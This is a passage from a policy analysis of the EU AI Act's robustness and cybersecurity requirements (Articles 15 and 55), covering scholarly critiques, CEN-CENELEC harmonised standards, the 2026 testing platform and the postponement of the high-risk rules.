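Nolte and colleagues examined Articles 15 and 55 in light of machine learning research. They mainly criticize the law, but several of their objections also challenge the JRC authors' approach.

They observed that researchers mostly study the robustness of models, while Article 15 regulates systems. Applying the research therefore requires assessing a system component by component and then drawing a conclusion about the whole. Sanchez and his co-authors can accept most of this, since their security assessment is meant to produce requirements for each component. But combining the results is still difficult, because two components can each pass their tests and still fail together, for example if a filter removes details that the model needs. Some tests therefore have to attack the complete product in conditions close to real use.

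Nolte and colleagues also objected that the act leaves important terms undefined. It doesn't explain how much cybersecurity is "appropriate", and it uses "robustness" differently from many researchers. Article 15 uses the word for errors, faults and inconsistencies, and covers deliberate attacks under cybersecurity. In machine learning, resistance to deliberate attacks is usually called adversarial robustness, so an engineer could easily cite a result about attacks under robustness instead of cybersecurity.

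A risk assessment can define "appropriate" for one product, because the provider has to say which threats it considered and why its protections are enough, but it can't ensure that different providers set the same threshold. The paragraph of Article 15 that requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness doesn't mention cybersecurity by name. More consistent thresholds may come from technical standards such as *prEN 18282*, CEN's draft on the cybersecurity of AI systems.

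Another objection is that Article 15's paragraph on cybersecurity refers only to "technical solutions", although the article requires both technical and organisational measures against errors and faults. Organisational measures include staff training, access rules and procedures for reporting incidents. This poses a problem for the JRC's argument, because its own example is safe partly thanks to trained staff. If only technical measures counted, the provider could not use the staff's training to justify a weaker model.

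The paper's interpretation still seems the better one. The cybersecurity paragraph begins with a general duty to be resilient and doesn't limit the ways of fulfilling it to technical solutions. Article 26 separately requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, to take technical and organisational measures to follow the provider's instructions, but this divides the responsibility between provider and deployer. A provider can specify that only trained staff may operate the system, but it can't make a hospital keep enough trained staff on the night shift. A careful assessment would therefore consider what happens when deployers don't follow the instructions.

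Nolte and colleagues compared the duties for general-purpose models in Article 55 with those for high-risk systems. Article 55 requires cybersecurity but has no separate robustness requirement like the one in Article 15. The JRC authors' reasoning offers only a partial answer, because the robustness requirement applies to a high-risk system that a company builds with the model, but not to a general chatbot that the act doesn't class as high-risk, even if millions of people use the model through it.

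### The 2026 testing platform

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the JRC the related task of building a secure testing platform with ENISA by the last quarter of 2026. Public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure would use the platform to test how well AI performs at jobs such as finding software vulnerabilities and responding to attacks, before relying on AI in sensitive settings.

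Participants would use their own tools and access to AI models, and pay their own costs. ENISA, in coordination with the JRC, would control access and compile the results. The platform would include cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where testers can launch attacks without endangering real services. The Commission prefers to expand existing ranges, and says that a platform the JRC already manages could be upgraded for some of this work.

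The testing platform would establish whether a model or system is suitable for a particular security task. For example, it could show that an AI tool quickly finds vulnerabilities in a simulated power network, without showing that the tool itself can resist prompt injection. The European Commission states that the platform is not meant to check whether general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. For that, the Commission plans to support a separate European evaluation capacity in 2027, which would assess models' risks and how well their safeguards work.

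Both the platform and the 2023 report address realistic conditions, which matter because a model that performs well on its own may perform badly once engineers connect it to other software. The action plan assigns the work to ENISA and the JRC as institutions, so it is not evidence that Sanchez is involved.

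## Definitions and technical standards for the AI Act

The argument that Article 15 applies to AI systems, and not directly to models, depends on the law distinguishing between the two. In a 2024 paper on this problem, Fernandez Llorca, Gomez, Sanchez and a fourth author compared how the Commission, the Parliament and the Council used four terms in their versions of the act: AI system, general purpose AI system, foundation model and generative AI. They wanted definitions that both AI experts and lawyers could use.

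### The four terms

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. A program for ranking job applicants, for example, was high-risk because its maker sold it for that use. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, had no single purpose. According to Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, negotiators were still discussing how to include such technology at the last minute, and the Parliament proposed public disclosures for every foundation model, whatever its risk category. Under that proposal, the definition of a foundation model would determine which companies had to make disclosures.

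A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. Fernandez Llorca and colleagues thought it more appropriate for a law to define foundation models by their general-purpose capabilities, measured with standardised evaluation methods, than by their size or amount of training data, although those are fairly easy to check.

There are good reasons to judge a model's generality by standardised evaluations rather than by its size. Smaller models keep becoming more capable, so a size limit soon goes out of date, and a very large model trained only on weather data may still do only one job. Generality matters to regulators because the same model can end up in hiring software, a medical device and a benefits chatbot. Without standardised evaluations, a provider could avoid the duties by choosing tests that its model does badly on. Someone still has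 to decide which tasks to test and what score counts as general, and both decisions will need regular revision.

The paper also argued that the law did not need a separate category for generative AI, because a definition of "AI system" that lists "content" among the outputs already covers it. It added that not all generative AI is based on foundation models. For example, a small network trained only to produce pictures of faces generates content but can't do anything else. A rule about labelling synthetic pictures should cover this network, but there is no reason to apply a rule meant for models that other companies build on.

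The final law is close to this advice. Its definition of an AI system, quoted in CDBF's *AI systems and general-purpose AI model*, covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs, including content. The Commission's 2021 proposal had already listed content as an output, so the match doesn't show that the paper had any influence.

The law defines "general-purpose AI models" rather than foundation models. *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, published by Tech Policy Press, treats the two terms as equivalent and quotes the law's description of such models as capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". This defines them by capability but doesn't specify a standardised evaluation. Article 51 comes closer to specifying one for models with systemic risk, since it mentions benchmarks. However, it also presumes that a model poses systemic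 risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations, which measures how the developer built the model rather than what it can do.

### How a harmonised standard comes about

Definitions determine who has a duty, but not how to fulfil it. Since 1985, EU product laws of this type have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards. The European Commission described the process in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

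The Commission first sends a request listing the legal requirements a standard should cover. It sent the request for the AI Act to CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, in May 2023 and updated it in June 2025. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. A joint committee called JTC 21 writes the standards by consensus. Its experts come from industry, universities and civil society, and join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend as observers and point out where a draft departs from the law, but they don't write the text.

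When a standard is finished, the Commission checks it against the law. For AI it does this in-house, with support from the JRC. In February 2025 about a dozen officials from the JRC and the Commission's digital department reviewed all existing drafts. If the Commission is satisfied with a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The Parliament or a member state can object afterwards, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

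Only this publication creates the presumption of conformity. The European Commission explains that the presumption moves the burden of proof to the public authorities, who have to show that a product breaks the law. Companies may use their own methods instead of the standard, but then they have to show that those methods are good enough. An annex to each standard maps its clauses to the articles of the act, so a company that follows a standard on data quality is not presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements.

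### What the 2024 brief expects

In October 2024, while JTC 21 was still drafting the standards, Soler Garrido and colleagues, including Sanchez, set out six features they expected them to have.

The standards should protect the people affected by AI, but existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using it. If a bank's model wrongly rejects a small group of loan applicants, the bank loses little business, while the applicants may be unable to buy a home. The Commission found this mismatch in ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and requested a new European standard on quality management.

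The standards should also deal with products, since a well-managed company can still sell unsafe ones. This means covering an AI system from the first idea until after the sale, when the provider monitors and updates it.

According to the paper, requirements should be prescriptive and clear. A document that only offers guidance can't give a presumption of conformity. But too many requirements would, in the paper's words, be "highly counterproductive", especially if they were abstract or open-ended.

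The fourth feature was that the core requirements should apply across sectors and types of system. More specific standards could supplement them when necessary, for example for computer vision. Providers would also need guidance on applying the general requirements to their own products.

Standards should keep up with the state of the art, because many existing ones don't address generative AI. The Commission's request covers high-risk systems that contain a general-purpose model, so the standards have to work for those systems. It doesn't cover the duties of companies that make general-purpose models.

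Finally, the standards should fit together. For instance, detailed logs help investigators find out why a system failed, but they also create another store of personal data to protect. JTC 21 had listed 37 standardisation activities by then and, according to the paper, a small number of these were likely to contain most of the core requirements.

The brief's entry on robustness expresses doubt that a standard could list every useful technique or prescribe one measure for every AI system. It calls for standards that give providers guidance on how to choose suitable measures, under what conditions to test, and how to monitor and report the results. This continues the group's 2020 proposal for tests adapted to the context of use.

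According to the brief, existing cybersecurity controls, such as those in the ISO/IEC 27000 family, would probably suit the servers and networks underneath an AI system, but attacks such as data poisoning and evasion needed their own requirements. Most existing work on these attacks was only guidance, so the main task was to define how a provider assesses security risks and plans its protections. Standards could set security objectives and explain how to verify them through testing, even if they couldn't name the right protection for every product. The objectives would apply mainly to the whole system, particularly where defences for the model can't be perfectly effective, a point for which the brief cites the group's 2023 report.

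For the benefits chatbot in the previous section, a standard could require the provider to set an objective, such as preventing users from obtaining other people's records, and then to attack the finished product and document the results. It could not sensibly prescribe an input filter.

The brief also calls for "technical and organisational measures" on cybersecurity. It was evidently written on the view that a standard can cover staff training or access rules, even though Article 15 refers to "technical solutions", a phrase Nolte and colleagues criticised.

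### Casarosa's doubts about cybersecurity standards

In February 2024, before the law was final, the legal scholar Casarosa argued in *The risk of unreliable standards* that the act relies on standards without ensuring that they will be detailed, current or open to outside scrutiny.

One of her complaints is that Article 15 deals only with model training and neglects attacks on systems in use, such as model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it. This objection is weak because the final article names adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks, and attackers use both against finished models. Soler Garrido and colleagues also wanted the standards to cover these threats specifically.

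Her criticism about updates is stronger. A cybersecurity standard can go out of date quickly, and she found no timetable for revising the common specifications that the Commission can adopt if no suitable standard exists. The brief acknowledges that new threats "constantly emerge", and its emphasis on risk assessment partly answers her criticism. A requirement to identify current attacks and test against them stays useful for longer than a list of the attacks known in 2024. But it still depends on the provider's knowledge of new attacks, and the brief doesn't propose a revision schedule either.

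Casarosa also questioned who has influence. ENISA has only an advisory role, while CEN and CENELEC sit on the same advisory forum and so can advise on requests they will then receive. The brief notes that the Commission's request requires measures to help small companies and civil society take part, but outsiders have found it hard to check how well this works. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements. When the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory asked who the committee's experts worked for, the Commission replied that it held no documents with that information.

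The group complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the standards work. In her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, the Ombudsman found no maladministration and considered the Commission's review of finished standards meaningful. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. Her decision answers the worry that nobody checks these private bodies' work, though outsiders still can't easily see how they reached a compromise.

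### Is a general robustness standard possible?

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, criticised the brief directly. They argued that robustness is not a fixed property of an AI system. An engineer has to specify which aspect of performance should remain stable, and which changes it should withstand. One common type of test can be written as:

$$M(f,D)-M(f,D')\le\tau$$

Here $f$ is the AI system and $M$ is a measure of its performance, such as the share of tumours it detects. $D$ is the ordinary test data, $D'$ is the same kind of data after some disturbance, and $\tau$ is the largest acceptable drop. Article 15 doesn't specify $M$, $D'$ or $\tau$.

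The right choices can differ even between similar products. Tamponi and colleagues compared two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. The first network detected kidney cancer in tissue samples, and its developers tested it with six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. The second detected signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its developers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and tested it on American ones to see whether it still worked on a different population. Both teams measured the change in how well the network separated positive from negative cases, but a good result on one test would be little evidence of a good result on the other.

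Tamponi and colleagues therefore thought the brief was too demanding. The requirements were meant to be general enough for every sector yet clear enough to guide a particular test, which they called "a hardly feasible ambition". They feared that general standards would leave so much to interpretation that companies could get by with superficial compliance.

This criticism somewhat overstates the disagreement. Tamponi and colleagues describe the brief as allowing sector-specific provisions only when "strictly necessary", but the brief says "when necessary" and mentions standards for particular types of system. A general standard can also set out a clear procedure, such as requiring the makers of the tuberculosis network to identify the populations it will serve, justify the measure and the acceptable drop, and test on data from another hospital.

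Such a standard can't make two companies choose the same $\tau$. One might accept a drop of two percentage points and its competitor a drop of ten, both with a documented justification. Where providers assess their own products, no outside assessor has to compare these decisions before the products are sold. On this point Tamponi and colleagues have the better argument, at least for uses where people need to compare products or rely on a minimum level of performance.

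They proposed several layers of standards. General standards would set out shared principles and vocabulary, and standards for each domain would list likely disturbances and suitable tests. The standards bodies would also maintain a repository of good practice, where companies could suggest new methods between official revisions. The repository would help with the problem of outdated standards that Casarosa raised, although its methods would only be informative and not carry a presumption of conformity by themselves.

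The main drawback of dozens of domain standards is that they would need many more specialists and agreements. Soler Garrido and colleagues reported that reaching agreement on the general standards was already testing the limits of the committees' decision-making. It seems sensible to finish the general standards first and then add specific ones where the risks are highest, but companies would have to work with vague thresholds in the meantime.

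### Standards and deadlines in late 2026

According to the brief, it was crucial that standards be available well before August 2026, when the first high-risk rules were due to apply. The standards weren't available that early. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

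In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* announced the first standard to support the act, EN 18286 on quality management. The standard gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision on it (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). It describes how a provider should organise its work to comply with the act, but it doesn't set the technical requirements of Article 15, so a company that follows it can't presume that its product is robust or secure.

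The standards on robustness and cybersecurity, like all the others, were still in development in October 2026. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It refers the makers of these models to a voluntary code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

These delays changed the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, and the Parliament insisted on fixed dates to make the timing predictable, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reported. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, dated 8 July 2026, cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. It entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the original deadline.

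The rules for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date has moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Because the dates are fixed, the duties will apply even if the standards are late again. A provider without a standard to follow would have to justify its own security assessment. The group's 2023 report would help somewhat with that, but would give no presumption of conformity.

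Some providers will also be able to show that they meet the cybersecurity requirement through the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of products with digital elements. The 2026 regulation confirms that a high-risk AI system that meets that law's essential requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, as far as its declaration of conformity covers the same points. The provider still needs its own tests for accuracy and robustness, which this rule doesn't cover.
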